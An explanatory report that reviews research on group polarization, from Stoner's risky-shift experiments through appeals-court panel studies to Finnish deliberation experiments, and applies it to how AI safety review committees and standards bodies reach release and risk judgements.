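# How the make-up of a group shapes AI safety decisions in labs and standards bodies

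## What group polarization is, and who decides on AI safety

Group polarization is the tendency of a group's members to come out of a discussion with a stronger version of the view they already leaned towards. Social psychologists have studied it since the 1960s, mostly with students, ordinary citizens and mock jurors. It matters for AI safety because small groups in AI companies and standards bodies judge whether a model is safe to release and what a safety requirement means in practice. The members of these groups often have similar training, the same employer and a similar outlook.

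Suppose five reviewers at an AI company must estimate the chance that releasing a new model leads to severe harm, and the company holds a model back if the estimate reaches 10 per cent. Before they meet, each writes down a figure: 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8 per cent. Four of them have reasons for thinking the safeguards will hold and one has a worry, so most of what they hear in an hour of discussion suggests that the risk is low. They settle on 2 per cent, the lowest of their original estimates, whereas taking the median would have given 3 per cent and averaging would have given 4.

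The same process can move a group in the opposite direction. Suppose a second group is reviewing a model that did badly in testing, and its typical estimate is 30 per cent. Each member has noticed a different failure, and after comparing notes they settle on 40 per cent.

A group's drift is the change in its typical judgement from before discussion to after it. The first group shows complacent drift, towards judging a risk lower, and the second shows alarmed drift, towards judging it higher. Both groups are like-minded, meaning that all their members start on the same side of the question, here the same side of the 10 per cent line. The reviewer at 8 per cent is more worried than the others but would still release the model. A mixed group has members on both sides. The figures are invented, but the pattern is typical. Chicago Booth's *Polarization*, an excerpt from a 2015 book by Cass Sunstein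 and Reid Hastie, gives a similar illustration on a likelihood scale from zero to eight. A group with a median of six before discussion will usually end at seven, and a group that starts at three will usually end at two.

### From the "risky shift" to a general rule

Researchers first saw the effect in decisions about risk. Stoner (1961), in *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested the common belief that groups are more cautious than individuals. Male graduate students of industrial management answered questions about how much risk to take, first alone and then as a group that had to agree. In problems of this type, people give the lowest chance of success at which a risky but rewarding option would be worth trying, so a lower number means more willingness to take risks. Sunstein (2000), in *Deliberative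 Trouble?*, an essay on what such experiments mean for law and politics, reports that twelve of the thirteen groups moved towards greater risk and that the members' private opinions shifted the same way.

That second part matters because a group can announce a bold decision that half its members privately doubt. Some psychologists use "choice shift" for movement in the group's decision and "group polarization" for movement in what individuals think. In the early experiments, the two occurred together. *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking* (1962), which used twelve everyday dilemmas, found the same increase in risk-taking in private answers after discussion as in the group decisions, and the increase persisted two to six weeks later. If safety reviewers behave the same way, the five who settled on 2 per cent would carry that belief into the next review.

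Researchers called the effect the "risky shift", but the name soon proved too narrow because groups reliably became more careful on some problems, such as whether to marry or whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. On many questions where Americans shifted towards risk, Taiwanese participants shifted towards caution. According to Chicago Booth, the Americans started out inclined to take the risk and the Taiwanese started out averse to it, and discussion pushed each group further in the direction it already leaned. The direction of the shift can also depend on the odds. In *Group Risk-Taking in a Two-Choice Situation*, Zajonc, Wolosin and colleagues held the expected value of two outcomes constant and varied their probabilities. Groups shifted towards caution when the probabilities were 60 and 40 per cent, and tended towards risk when they were 80 and 20.

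In 1969, the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni extended research on group discussion from risk-taking to attitudes. They had French students discuss Charles de Gaulle, then the country's president, and Americans. According to Brauer (1995), the students began favourable to de Gaulle and unfavourable to Americans, and discussion strengthened both attitudes. The sample was narrow, consisting of 140 male secondary school students according to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*. McCauley's (1972) *Extremity shifts, risk shifts and attitude shifts after group discussion* reports that Moscovici and Zavalloni proposed that shifts in risk-taking and shifts in attitude are both examples of a general tendency of groups to polarize opinion.

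The term "group polarization" is slightly misleading, because in everyday speech a polarized group is one that has split into two camps. In group polarization, the members move closer together and converge on a position more extreme than their starting average. Sunstein notes that in Stoner's data, groups shifted most on questions where they already leaned heavily one way, and little or not at all on questions where they started near the middle of the scale.

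Two differences may limit how well these results apply to a release decision. One is that Stoner's students were choosing how much risk to accept, while safety reviewers must first estimate how large a risk is. This difference probably matters less than the other, since experimenters have found polarization on obscure questions of fact as well as on questions of value.

The other gap is harder to close, because a release is ultimately a yes-or-no decision. *Dichotomous choices on life-dilemma problems, subjective expected utility, and the group shift* found that discussion shifted people's answers about the lowest acceptable probability but hardly changed their answers when the question was simply whether to take the risk. For example, the first invented group releases the model whether its estimate is 3 per cent or 2, and the second holds it back whether its estimate is 30 or 40. Drift changes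 the decision only for a group that starts close to the threshold for release, and if that threshold is near the middle of the scale, Stoner's pattern suggests that such a group will drift least. Drift may still do damage when the decision stays the same, because managers may drop a safeguard after reading an estimate of 2 per cent that they would have kept at 4, and the next review then starts from the lower figure. This is an inference, though, as nobody in these experiments was reviewing an AI model.

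### Conformity, groupthink and cascades

Conformity is yielding to what the others think. Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines, a task on which they normally erred less than 1 per cent of the time. When the rest of the group unanimously gave a wrong answer, people also answered wrongly in 36.8 per cent of rounds, although nobody had offered reasons. Conformity could explain why the reviewer at 8 per cent came down towards the others, but not why the others also moved down, away from the average and from that reviewer.

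In 1972, the psychologist Irving Janis used the term groupthink for a failure of decision-making in close-knit groups, whose members want agreement so much that they stop weighing the alternatives properly. Group polarization is a shift in opinion rather than a faulty process, and it can occur among strangers who are all arguing in good faith. In *The Law of Group Polarization*, Sunstein (1999) says that Janis, though he did not discuss polarization, reached much the same practical conclusion, that deliberating groups need a range of reasonable views.

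In an information cascade, people speak or act in turn, and later ones follow earlier ones because they have little information of their own. If the first two reviewers in a round-table both say "low risk", a third with no strong evidence may reasonably agree. The fourth then hears three matching opinions, only one or two of which are independent. A cascade can happen without discussion, whereas polarization involves discussion and can shift everyone's views at the same time.

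### Drift and error

Experimenters measure drift by how much more extreme a group has become than it was at the start, on whatever scale they gave it, so a group can drift towards the truth or away from it. Suppose a group's estimate of the chance of severe harm moves from 3 per cent to 2. If the real chance is 1 per cent, the discussion made the estimate more accurate, but if it is 8 per cent, the discussion made the estimate worse and persuaded the one member who had been right to give up the correct figure.

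Chicago Booth acknowledges that polarization moves a group closer to the truth if the group already leans towards the right answer, but amplifies the mistake if it leans towards a wrong one. People who underestimate how long a task will take, for example, underestimate it further in groups. Sunstein adds that the abolition of slavery probably owed something to polarization among abolitionists. But he objects that when people shift because they have heard a one-sided selection of arguments, or because they want to keep their standing with colleagues, the shift gives little reason to trust the new position more than the old one.

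One exception is that when one or more members know the answer to a factual question, the group tends to move towards it. This is more useful to a safety committee when those members can demonstrate the answer. A member can look up whether a model completed a particular hacking task and show the others the result, but a reviewer who happens to be right about the chance of severe harm over the next year cannot prove it at the meeting.

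A group can be badly wrong without drifting. If all five reviewers rely on the same test, and the test misses a capability that the model has, their figures are too low before anyone speaks. Mistakes that people make together because they share evidence, training or incentives are called correlated errors. Five judges who agree give much stronger evidence than one if they are independent, but not if they are repeating the same oversight, however calmly they discuss it. The remedy for drift may therefore do nothing for correlated errors, and vice versa.

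If the test was poor, the reviewer at 8 per cent is the most useful person in the room to the others. Disagreement from someone who holds the view is authentic dissent, unlike disagreement from a colleague whom the chair has assigned to argue the other side and who may not believe any of it.

### Enclaves, mixed groups and deliberative polls

Sunstein uses the term enclave deliberation for discussion only among like-minded people, which he considers both dangerous and necessary. In mixed groups, low-status members tend to speak less and have less influence, so a view that only they hold may never develop unless they can first work it out among themselves. Junior safety researchers could be in this position. Sunstein worries most about insulated enclaves, whose members never have to engage with people who disagree.

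Opposing views within a group can converge. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 undergraduates, in which researchers built groups out of opposed subgroups. The subgroups moved strongly towards each other, and the ordinary polarization effect was present but small by comparison. How far opposed subgroups converge depends on the topic. In research that Sunstein reviews, they converged most on obscure facts, such as how far below sea level the town of Sodom lies, and least on familiar public controversies, such as capital punishment. By analogy, a mixed AI committee might find it easier to agree on how to read a test result than on whether advanced AI threatens humanity.

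A deliberative poll is even less like an enclave. The organisers survey a random sample of people and give them balanced briefing material. The participants then talk in moderated small groups and question experts before being surveyed again. James Fishkin, the political scientist who pioneered the method, found no systematic polarization. In an English poll on crime, the share of participants who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57 to 38 per cent. In another poll, support for making divorce harder to get rose from 36 to 57 per cent, so a minority view became the majority one.

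The polls differed from Stoner's groups in more than their mixture of people. They also had moderators and balanced documents, and participants didn't have to reach a group decision, so we can't isolate the effect of the mixture by comparing the two. Sunstein also points out that mock juries, which were mixed too, still produced shifts.

### The bodies that decide on AI safety

Two kinds of body make the decisions this report covers. The first sits inside or alongside an AI company. Its members use test results to judge whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to give real help to someone making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. They also judge whether its safeguards are good enough and whether the company should release it. These judgements build on one another. If the reviewers conclude that a model lacks some capability, they have little reason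 to examine the safeguards against its misuse, so a small early shift toward complacency could leave those safeguards unexamined.

Companies arrange this work differently. At OpenAI, staff on the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) review the safety evidence and make recommendations to the company's leadership. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees safety and security across OpenAI. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body outside management, holds certain oversight powers over the company.

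Standards committees work more slowly and less visibly, turning legal duties into technical requirements. A law may require the maker of an AI system to manage its risks and make it suitably accurate and robust, but someone then has to specify which risks to assess, which tests to use and what records to keep. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, does this for the European Union's AI Act. Its most important product is the harmonised standard, a type of European standard. Once the EU has cited one in its Official Journal, those who follow it are presumed to comply with the law. Drift in a committee of this kind would reach further than drift in a release review, because many companies would follow the resulting wording until somebody revised it. The committee might leave out a test if it drifted toward complacency, or require an expensive test that catches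 very little if it drifted toward alarm.

### Four views of how much membership matters

People who accept all of the above can still disagree about what to do. On the composition view, like-minded committees drift towards more extreme positions, and the remedy is to change their members. On the procedure view, good rules of discussion can offset like-mindedness, so the chair, the briefing papers and the order of speaking matter more than who the members are. On the expertise view, small groups of specialists who share an aim are preferable because they know the most and waste the least time. On the authority view, the mix of members matters less than who appoints them and whether anyone must act on their conclusions.

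The composition and procedure views disagree on whether like-minded people still polarize when someone runs the discussion well, and the evidence conflicts. The reference entry *Group polarization* contrasts Sunstein's claims about enclaves (groups of like-minded people) with two later studies, by Karpowitz and colleagues (2009) and by Grönlund and colleagues, that found no polarization in such groups.

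The composition and expertise views disagree about whether people who share an aim also lean the same way on a decision, and about how often specialists' leanings are correct. Two engineers may both want a safe release but disagree completely about whether a particular model is safe to release. If such disagreement is common among specialists, a committee of them is more mixed than it looks to outsiders.

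Defenders of the authority view can object to all three by asking what happens after the meeting. If the five reviewers had settled on 12 per cent instead of 2, would anything have obliged the company to keep to its own 10 per cent limit?

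## The case that like-minded committees drift

According to the composition view, a group's decision depends heavily on the opinions its members hold before they meet. The view's best-known defenders are the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the psychologist Reid Hastie and David Schkade, who studies judgement and decision-making. The bold version of their position is that anyone who knows what the members think beforehand can usually predict which way discussion will move them. This can happen without anyone bullying a colleague or hiding a test result. If the same is true of AI committees, whoever chooses the members largely determines the verdict.

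### Why agreement leads to drift

In the 1970s, the psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur argued that groups polarize because of the arguments their members hear. According to their persuasive-arguments theory, a person's opinion reflects the balance of arguments they know, and nobody knows all of them. When a group leans one way, most of the arguments raised favour that side, and some are new to each listener, so members leave with more reasons for what they already thought.

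Suppose a release committee has six members, and each knows three arguments for releasing a model and one against. Some of the arguments for release overlap, leaving twelve different ones across the committee. One member knows that the filter stopped nearly every dangerous request in testing, for example, and another knows that outside testers found nothing new. All six know the same argument against, perhaps that the hacking test was too easy. Once everybody has spoken, each member knows twelve arguments for release instead of three, and still only one against. Nobody has misled anyone, and the nine arguments each member has learnt may be a good reason to favour release more strongly.

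The result depends on which arguments the members share. If all six knew the same three arguments for release and each had a different worry, they would pool three arguments for and six against, and the committee might decide against release even though every member had leaned towards it. If all six knew the same four arguments, the balance would stay at 3 to 1 and the theory would give nobody a reason to move. A shared leaning is therefore a good guide to the direction of drift, but a list of the arguments each member knows would be a better one. Counting also gives every argument equal weight, whereas one demonstrated failure of a safeguard should outweigh a dozen reassuring remarks.

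A rival explanation is that people want their colleagues to think well of them, so when they learn that most of the group favours release, they move in that direction. Groups split evenly into two camps can help test the two explanations. Discussion should push the camps further apart if people follow their own camp, but narrow the gap if they respond to arguments, because each camp will hear new ones from the other. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports that the gap shrank a great deal in experiments with opposed subgroups, which favours the argument explanation.

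In 1977, the psychologists Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron objected that both processes are at work, with comparison motivating people to shift and arguments making the shift easier. Burnstein and Vinokur replied in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that arguments alone were an adequate explanation. In a 1986 review, Daniel Isenberg combined 33 independent effects from 21 published articles and concluded that the two mechanisms operate together, with arguments tending to have the larger effect. If he is right, a secret ballot might ease the pressure to fit in but would not make the pool of arguments any less lopsided.

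According to Chicago Booth, polarization is more likely and stronger in close-knit groups, whose members find an insider's argument more convincing and have more to lose by rejecting it. A leader who reminds everyone that they built the company together is likely to increase it. Sunstein and Hastie cite investment clubs, which lost a lot of money when their members were friends and did much better when members treated each other as colleagues. Clubs choose their own members, so friendship may not have caused the losses. Polarization experiments are often criticized for relying on groups of strangers. If close ties strengthen polarization, these experiments may understate how far a safety team that has worked together for two years would drift.

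People can become more extreme without hearing any new argument, because they grow more confident. Those who are unsure of a judgement tend to choose a moderate answer. When they find that others agree, they become surer and therefore more extreme. This is particularly dangerous when members' errors are correlated, because agreement that comes from a shared flawed test can be just as reassuring as agreement between independent judges.

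Repetition seems to matter too. Brauer varied how often each member of a group talked about an issue and how often each heard the others talk about it. Stating a view repeatedly made the speaker's attitude more extreme, and the effect was stronger in groups whose members reused one another's arguments. Someone at an AI company may become a little more convinced of the case for release each time they present it, first to a technical review, then to senior managers and then to a board committee. That sequence of meetings is ordinary, but its effect on the presenter is a guess from a laboratory result.

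### Mock juries and a Colorado experiment

The largest of these experiments concerned punitive damages, money that a US court orders a defendant to pay as punishment, on top of any compensation. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) studied more than 500 mock juries, made up of over 3,000 citizens eligible for jury service, and compared each jury's verdict with its members' views before discussion. The dollar award was systematically higher than the figure the jury's median member had favoured. When jurors instead rated the severity of punishment on a scale, discussion had the familiar effect of raising high ratings and lowering low ones.

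Discussion pulled dollar awards upwards but moved ratings in both directions, which doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the composition view. Schkade and his co-authors attribute the rise in awards to a "rhetorical asymmetry": people who argue for a higher award have an advantage over people who argue for a lower one. So the question itself can push a group in one direction, whoever its members are. AI committees may face similar asymmetries. "What if we're wrong?" is a hard question to answer in a safety meeting, and it may be just as hard in a launch meeting to answer a colleague who points out that a competitor has already released something similar.

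Mock jurors discuss the kind of case that real juries decide, so the study resembles committee work more closely than most questionnaires about risk do, although the jurors know that no defendant will pay.

The second experiment deliberately used like-minded groups. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) brought together 63 citizens from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. The researchers checked that the Boulder participants were liberal and the Colorado Springs participants conservative, then put them into groups of about six from the same city. Each group discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and tried to reach a joint decision on each. Participants recorded their own views anonymously before and after the discussions.

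On all three issues, the Boulder residents became more liberal and the Colorado Springs residents more conservative. The shift appeared in their anonymous answers, so they weren't just performing for the group. Members of the same group also agreed with each other more than they had at the start. Many people in the two cities held overlapping views before the discussions, and far fewer did afterwards.

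This experiment is a clean demonstration, but a small one. Its 63 participants made up only about ten groups, and members of a group influence each other, so the researchers had fewer than 63 independent observations. The experiment included no mixed groups, so it can't show how they would have fared under the same conditions. The discussions were brief, the topics already divided Americans by party, and the outcome had no consequences. Other experiments with like-minded groups have found no polarization.

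### Evidence from appeals courts

Judges on the US federal courts of appeals resemble an AI committee more closely than those volunteers do. They are trained professionals who often work with the same colleagues for years, and their decisions have consequences. They usually sit in panels of three and decide by majority. Courts assign cases to panels at random, so panels with different leanings should receive similar cases on average. Researchers use the party of the president who appointed a judge as a rough measure of that judge's leaning.

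In *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004) collected 4,958 published panel decisions, with 14,874 votes, on contested subjects such as affirmative action, sex discrimination and environmental regulation. They classified each vote as liberal or conservative by the usual political stereotypes. The table gives the percentage of liberal votes in the areas where a judge's party made a difference.

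| Judge appointed by | Two Republican-appointed colleagues | One colleague from each party | Two Democratic-appointed colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican president | 30 | 35 | 44 |
| Democratic president | 45 | 51 | 63 |

On three-judge panels, a Democratic appointee sitting with two Republican appointees voted almost exactly like a Republican appointee sitting with two Democratic appointees. Across the whole sample, the party of a judge's two colleagues affected the vote about as much (14 percentage points) as the judge's own party did (13 points). Panels of three Republican appointees reached a liberal decision 34 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for panels with one Democratic appointee, 50 per cent with two and 61 per cent with three.

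Part of that spread arises simply because a panel with more Democratic appointees starts with more liberal votes. The table is better evidence for the composition view, since it shows how judges of the same party vote when they sit with different colleagues. The experiments on life dilemmas left a doubt about whether discussion changes decisions or only the estimates behind them. The court figures weaken that doubt because they record yes-or-no decisions about who wins.

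These results don't establish that the judges drifted, meaning that they changed their minds during discussion, because nobody records a judge's opinion before the panel confers. Sunstein and colleagues offer three explanations. Like-minded judges may polarize. An outnumbered judge may go along with the majority, because a dissent takes time to write and seldom changes anything. Or a lone judge from the other party may restrain the majority by being ready to expose a decision that ignores the law. Votes alone can't distinguish these explanations. When a Democratic appointee's rate of liberal votes rises from 51 to 63 per cent on an all-Democratic panel, the cause could be polarization or the absence of a restraining Republican. Only polarization would count as drift, though someone choosing a committee may not care which it is, since either way one different member changes the outcome.

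The argument-pool explanation also fits courts less well than mock juries, because lawyers for the two sides of an appeal normally present opposing arguments to the judges. Sunstein and colleagues still think a lopsided pool best explains how one-party panels behave, because busy judges don't always work out the objections that a colleague from the other party would have raised. That's plausible, but the judges may also have read the losing side's case and given it too little weight. If so, giving a like-minded AI committee a balanced briefing paper might achieve less than its organisers hoped.

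This pattern had exceptions. On abortion and capital punishment, judges voted according to their own party regardless of who else was on the panel, presumably because their convictions were too firm for colleagues to change. In criminal appeals, disputes over government takings of private property and challenges to the reach of federal power, party made almost no difference. Sunstein and colleagues suggested that settled law, or a shared view of the right principles, led judges to agree in these cases. They expected party to matter much less outside the contested subjects they had chosen to study.

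Later evidence has gone against that expectation. *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions* (Cohen, 2024) covers about 670,000 cases from 1985 to 2020, including the many routine ones that earlier researchers had left out. About 550,000 were between a seemingly weaker party and a stronger one, such as a prisoner and the prison authorities, or an individual and a bank. The weaker party got the more favourable outcome from 15 per cent of all-Republican panels and 20 per cent of all-Democratic ones. In immigration cases, the figures were 10 and 20 per cent. In about 199,000 criminal appeals, they were 11 and 16 per cent, whereas the 2004 study had found no difference in 1,176 published criminal decisions from three courts. The published version (Cohen, 2025) covers about 640,000 decisions and reaches the same conclusion.

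The effect looks larger in relative terms than in absolute terms. *The Pervasive Influence of Political Affiliation on Circuit Court Decisions* (2024), Cohen's summary for general readers, puts the increase between all-Republican and all-Democratic panels at 55 per cent of the baseline. The raw rates of 15 and 20 per cent differ by five cases in a hundred. Over 35 years that difference affects many people, but it still leaves plenty of room for the law and the facts to influence decisions.

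Cohen also tested the argument, made by former chief judges Harry Edwards and Patricia Wald, that the law decides most appeals and the judges' politics do not. In support, Edwards cited the fact that panels are nearly always unanimous. About 97 per cent of the decisions in Cohen's data were unanimous, but even among these, outcomes varied with the number of Democratic appointees on the panel. A unanimous safety committee therefore gives less assurance than it seems to, because a committee with different members might have unanimously reached the opposite decision.

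Cohen's figures for cases between unequal parties suggest that a panel's make-up affects its decisions even when the majority stays the same. Replacing one judge on an all-Republican panel with a Democratic appointee raises the rate of outcomes in favour of the weaker party from 15 to 16 per cent. A second replacement gives Democratic appointees the majority and raises the rate to 17 per cent. Replacing the last Republican appointee has the largest effect, raising it to 20 per cent. Party-line voting alone would not explain this last increase, because Democratic appointees already had the majority. Cohen's possible explanations include group polarization among Democratic appointees, a greater openness to persuasion and a greater wish to avoid a dissent.

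Expertise doesn't seem to cancel the effect either. In *Small-Group Dynamics, Ideology, and Decision Making on the US Courts of Appeals*, Miller and Curry (2017) found that judges who specialise in an area of law vote more consistently with their ideology than non-specialists do, and that judges who sit with a specialist are especially likely to vote the specialist's way. A committee with one respected expert on biological weapons might likewise follow that expert, whichever way they lean.

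The court studies address most of the standard complaints about laboratory groups. Judges aren't strangers, a great deal is at stake, and Cohen's routine cases show that the pattern extends well beyond hot political topics. The studies only partly address the complaint about short discussions, because judges have time to study a case but the studies don't measure how long they debate it. Judges also differ from AI committee members in that rival political parties selected them, partly for their outlook, while AI committee members have no such convenient label. A member's training as an engineer or a lawyer, or their work on safety or product, may predict much less about how they will judge a particular model.

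### What to expect from a safety team and a product team

Suppose a company's safety team and product team review the same model in separate meetings, and the limit for release is again a 10 per cent chance of severe harm. The safety team's median estimate is 15 per cent and the product team's is 5. On the composition view, the safety team's median should rise, perhaps to 20 per cent, and the product team's should fall, perhaps to 3. Within each team, estimates should converge and members should become more confident in them. If the Colorado result carries over, a cautious product manager and a relaxed safety researcher who would have agreed before the meetings may disagree afterwards. Executives who receive two confident and opposite reports could easily mistake them for independent assessments, even though the separate meetings created part of the disagreement.

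The safety team won't always be the most cautious group, because the direction of drift depends on members' initial views of the model under review. A safety team that designed the safeguards and has seen them hold for a year may come to trust them more through discussion, while a product team still recovering from an embarrassing incident may grow more cautious. An organisation that staffs a committee with safety specialists may therefore not get the permanent bias towards caution it hopes for.

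The exceptions in the court data suggest that like-minded committees should drift least when a test can settle the question, as clear precedent does in court, and when reviewers' convictions are as firm as those of judges in capital cases. They are most likely to drift on questions that no test can settle and on which reviewers hold less firm views, such as how far to trust a safeguard that has worked so far.

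Evidence from the courts also suggests that one outsider can change a decision without having enough votes to determine it, so a single safety researcher in the launch meeting might make a difference, though how much is hard to predict. In Cohen's cases between unequal parties, a lone Democratic appointee on a Republican-majority panel was associated with a change of one percentage point, and a lone Republican appointee on a Democratic-majority panel with a change of three. A company couldn't use those figures to work out which of its own teams is more inclined to listen.

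## The case that good discussion rules can offset like-mindedness

The like-minded groups in the Colorado experiment had no briefing papers, moderator or discussion rules. Researchers who study deliberative democracy, in which citizens weigh arguments together before a decision, think this explains much of the result. They have done the most to develop the procedure view, the idea that polarization comes from unstructured talk and that a balanced briefing, a moderator and a norm of giving reasons should prevent it, even in a like-minded group. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie accept that outside administrators or independent information might dampen the effect, but they think either could also intensify it.

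The political scientists Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and two colleagues say that discussion changes minds in two ways, through social pressure and through weighing the merits. Social pressure, including deference to confident speakers, should make a group more uniform and more extreme. The researchers see no reason to expect weighing the merits to move opinion in any particular direction. Someone who learns more about a question may find that their old opinion was too strong or too timid. If a discussion consists mostly of weighing the merits, groups should therefore polarize about half the time.

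### How a deliberative poll works

Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to encourage participants to weigh the merits and to keep social pressure low. Running one takes a lot of work, as America in One Room, held in Dallas in September 2019, shows. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited the participants. *Can We Deliberate Please*, in Democracy Journal, reports that NORC's researchers used a postal address file to choose census tracts at random, then blocks, then individual addresses. They contacted 30,000 people and surveyed the roughly 40 per cent who said they would consider taking part. After several months they had a sample of 523 registered voters from 47 states. *How Polarized is America . . . Really?*, by Dennis, Fishkin and colleagues, also lists a control group of 844.

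Between their first and second surveys, the participants read briefing materials that experts from both parties had vetted. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) describes how, in Dallas, they discussed immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy in small moderated groups, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with each other.

Some of the less visible rules may matter just as much. Organisers of deliberative polls assign people to small groups at random, survey them anonymously, and don't ask the groups to decide anything. They discourage votes, shows of hands, and statements about which policy a participant prefers. A participant can argue that a policy would raise rents without declaring for or against it, so there is no running tally to influence the others.

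Before the weekend, Democrats and Republicans were far apart on 26 of the 49 proposals in the survey. Afterwards they were closer on 22 of the 26, and significantly closer on 19, according to Stanford News (2021). Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, also found a large fall in hostility between the parties. However, participants seem to have ultimately gone back to their old views, according to PolicyEd (2022), a teaching site. Such a reversal would matter less to a release committee, which acts on what its members think that week, than to a standards committee that meets for years.

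These figures measure the distance between two parties across the whole sample. They don't show whether each small group moved towards the side it already favoured, which is what matters for a committee.

### Inside the small groups

Luskin, Fishkin and their colleagues tackled that question by pooling 21 deliberative polls from the United States, Britain, the EU, China, Australia and Bulgaria. The polls had 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Most groups discussed several issues, which gave the researchers 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. They put every attitude on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and defined polarization as

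P = S × (group mean after discussion − group mean before),

where S is 1 if the group started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below. A group that moves from 0.6 to 0.7 has a P of 0.1, and so does a group that moves from 0.4 to 0.3. A group that moves from 0.6 to 0.5 has a P of −0.1, which counts as moderation.

They also measured homogenization, the fall in the standard deviation of members' attitudes, and domination, the movement of the group's mean towards the initial views of its men, its better-educated members or its richer members.

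| Measure | Share of cases in which it occurred | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Polarization | 45.4 per cent | −0.022 |
| Homogenization | 59.5 per cent | 0.013 |
| Domination | 44.7 to 48.5 per cent, depending on the type of advantage | −0.015 to 0.008 |

All these averages are tiny on a scale of 0 to 1. Participants did change their opinions, by about 0.2 on average, but they didn't move systematically towards the extremes.

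This is much more evidence than the Colorado experiment provides, but applying it to a committee raises three problems. An average across groups is a poor guide to a single group, and a company may have only one release committee. Polarization still occurred in 45 per cent of cases, though it was usually slight. A group's average can also stay the same while its members' views change. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that people take up well-reasoned arguments selectively, in patterns that the standard measures may miss.

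A more serious problem is that random assignment produces mixed groups, and Luskin and his colleagues list this mixture among the likely reasons for their result. A defender of the composition view can therefore accept every number in the table and attribute the result to the mixture.

Finally, the researchers suggest using the amount of polarization to judge how deliberative a discussion was. If that test were applied strictly, no discussion that polarized would count as deliberative. To avoid this circularity and separate the effect of the rules from that of mixed membership, researchers have to fix the rules in advance and apply them to like-minded groups, as teams in Finland did twice.

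### Immigration: like-minded and mixed groups under the same rules

*Deliberation within and across Enclaves* (Grönlund, Herne and Setälä, 2013) reports an experiment in which 207 people from the Turku region discussed immigration in the spring of 2012. The researchers first asked a random sample of residents 14 questions and scored each person from 0 (most opposed to immigration) to 14 (most favourable). They left out people near the middle and divided the rest into critics and supporters. They then randomly assigned participants to like-minded groups (five of critics and ten of supporters) or to eleven mixed groups, each with four critics and four supporters.

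All 26 groups followed the same procedure. Participants heard a short factual briefing and received written rules to respect others, justify their opinions and stay open to other views. Trained moderators intervened only if the conversation stalled or became disrespectful, or if someone dominated it or withdrew. Each session took about four hours, including lunch.

Critics in like-minded groups moved 0.67 points towards the supporters, although according to the composition view they should have become more critical. Three weeks later they were 1.1 points from where they had started. Critics in mixed groups moved further, from 4.33 to 6.12. Supporters in mixed groups hardly changed. Supporters in like-minded groups became slightly more favourable, which was the only clear sign of polarization.

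The control group makes this result less impressive. Its 369 volunteers filled in the surveys but didn't attend, and their opinions changed too. Critics became more favourable by 0.49 points and supporters less favourable by 0.51. Some of this is probably chance, since people who give extreme answers once tend to give milder ones the next time. If we subtract the control group's changes, the like-minded critics moved by only about 0.2 points during the event, while the like-minded supporters polarized by more than half a point. On this reading, the rules prevented polarization among critics but not among supporters.

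Every significant change was towards tolerance, so participants may have felt pressure to sound tolerant in front of university researchers. The researchers reply that the surveys were anonymous, that critics who took part moved further than critics in the control group, and that the like-minded critics kept moving after going home. The second point is strong for critics in mixed groups but weak for those in like-minded groups, where the difference was small. The third is better, but the control group didn't take the final survey, so we can't tell whether its critics kept moving too.

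The briefing is another possible explanation. Participants answered 43 per cent of the questions about immigration correctly before the event and 63 per cent afterwards, with similar gains in like-minded and mixed groups. But critics who learned more didn't change their opinions significantly more than the others, and the organisers had left contested subjects such as crime and unemployment out of the briefing.

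The researchers favour the explanation that people find it hard to defend an argument based on prejudice when they have to give reasons others could accept. That may be welcome in a debate on immigration, but a similar effect could cause trouble in a safety review. Suppose the people who favour release can cite forty test results, while a worried colleague has only a suspicion that the tests missed something. A strict norm of giving reasons might favour the side with better documents, and the committee's own rules would then cause complacent drift. This is speculation, but it's a reason to ask how a rule affects arguments that are hard to document.

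### The Swedish language: the same kind of group with and without rules

Every group in the immigration experiment had rules and a moderator, so the experiment couldn't show what would have happened without them. A second Finnish experiment, in November 2014, varied whether groups had them. Participants discussed the status of Swedish, Finland's second official language, which Finnish-speaking pupils must study at school. *Samtal om svenskan* (Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed 187 Finnish speakers, all in like-minded groups, who talked for two hours either face to face or online.

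About half the participants had an active moderator and five rules. Everyone had to have an equal chance to take part, and nobody could claim the final truth, since no opinion was right or wrong. Participants also had to justify their opinions, treat each other with respect and try to see the question from other people's positions. In the other groups, a member of the research team was present but didn't intervene. The table shows opinions on a scale from 0 to 14, with higher scores more favourable to Swedish.

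| Starting view | Type of discussion | Score before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Rules and moderator | 4.15 | +0.32 |
| Critical | Free talk | 4.15 | −0.25 |
| Favourable | Rules and moderator | 10.24 | −0.03 |
| Favourable | Free talk | 10.18 | +0.37 |

Free talk moved both camps towards their own extreme, though the critics' shift was small enough to be chance. With rules and a moderator, neither camp polarized. Social pressure to be tolerant can't easily explain this, because in free talk the critics moved away from the tolerant answer. On a combined measure of both camps, where a positive number meant polarization, the score was 0.31 for free talk and −0.16 for structured talk.

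This experiment is the best evidence for the procedure view because the rules were assigned at random and everyone was in a like-minded group. All the participants received the same neutral information pack, including those who went on to polarize. A company that circulates a balanced paper and then lets its reviewers talk as usual is therefore relying on a measure that wasn't enough to prevent polarization in this experiment.

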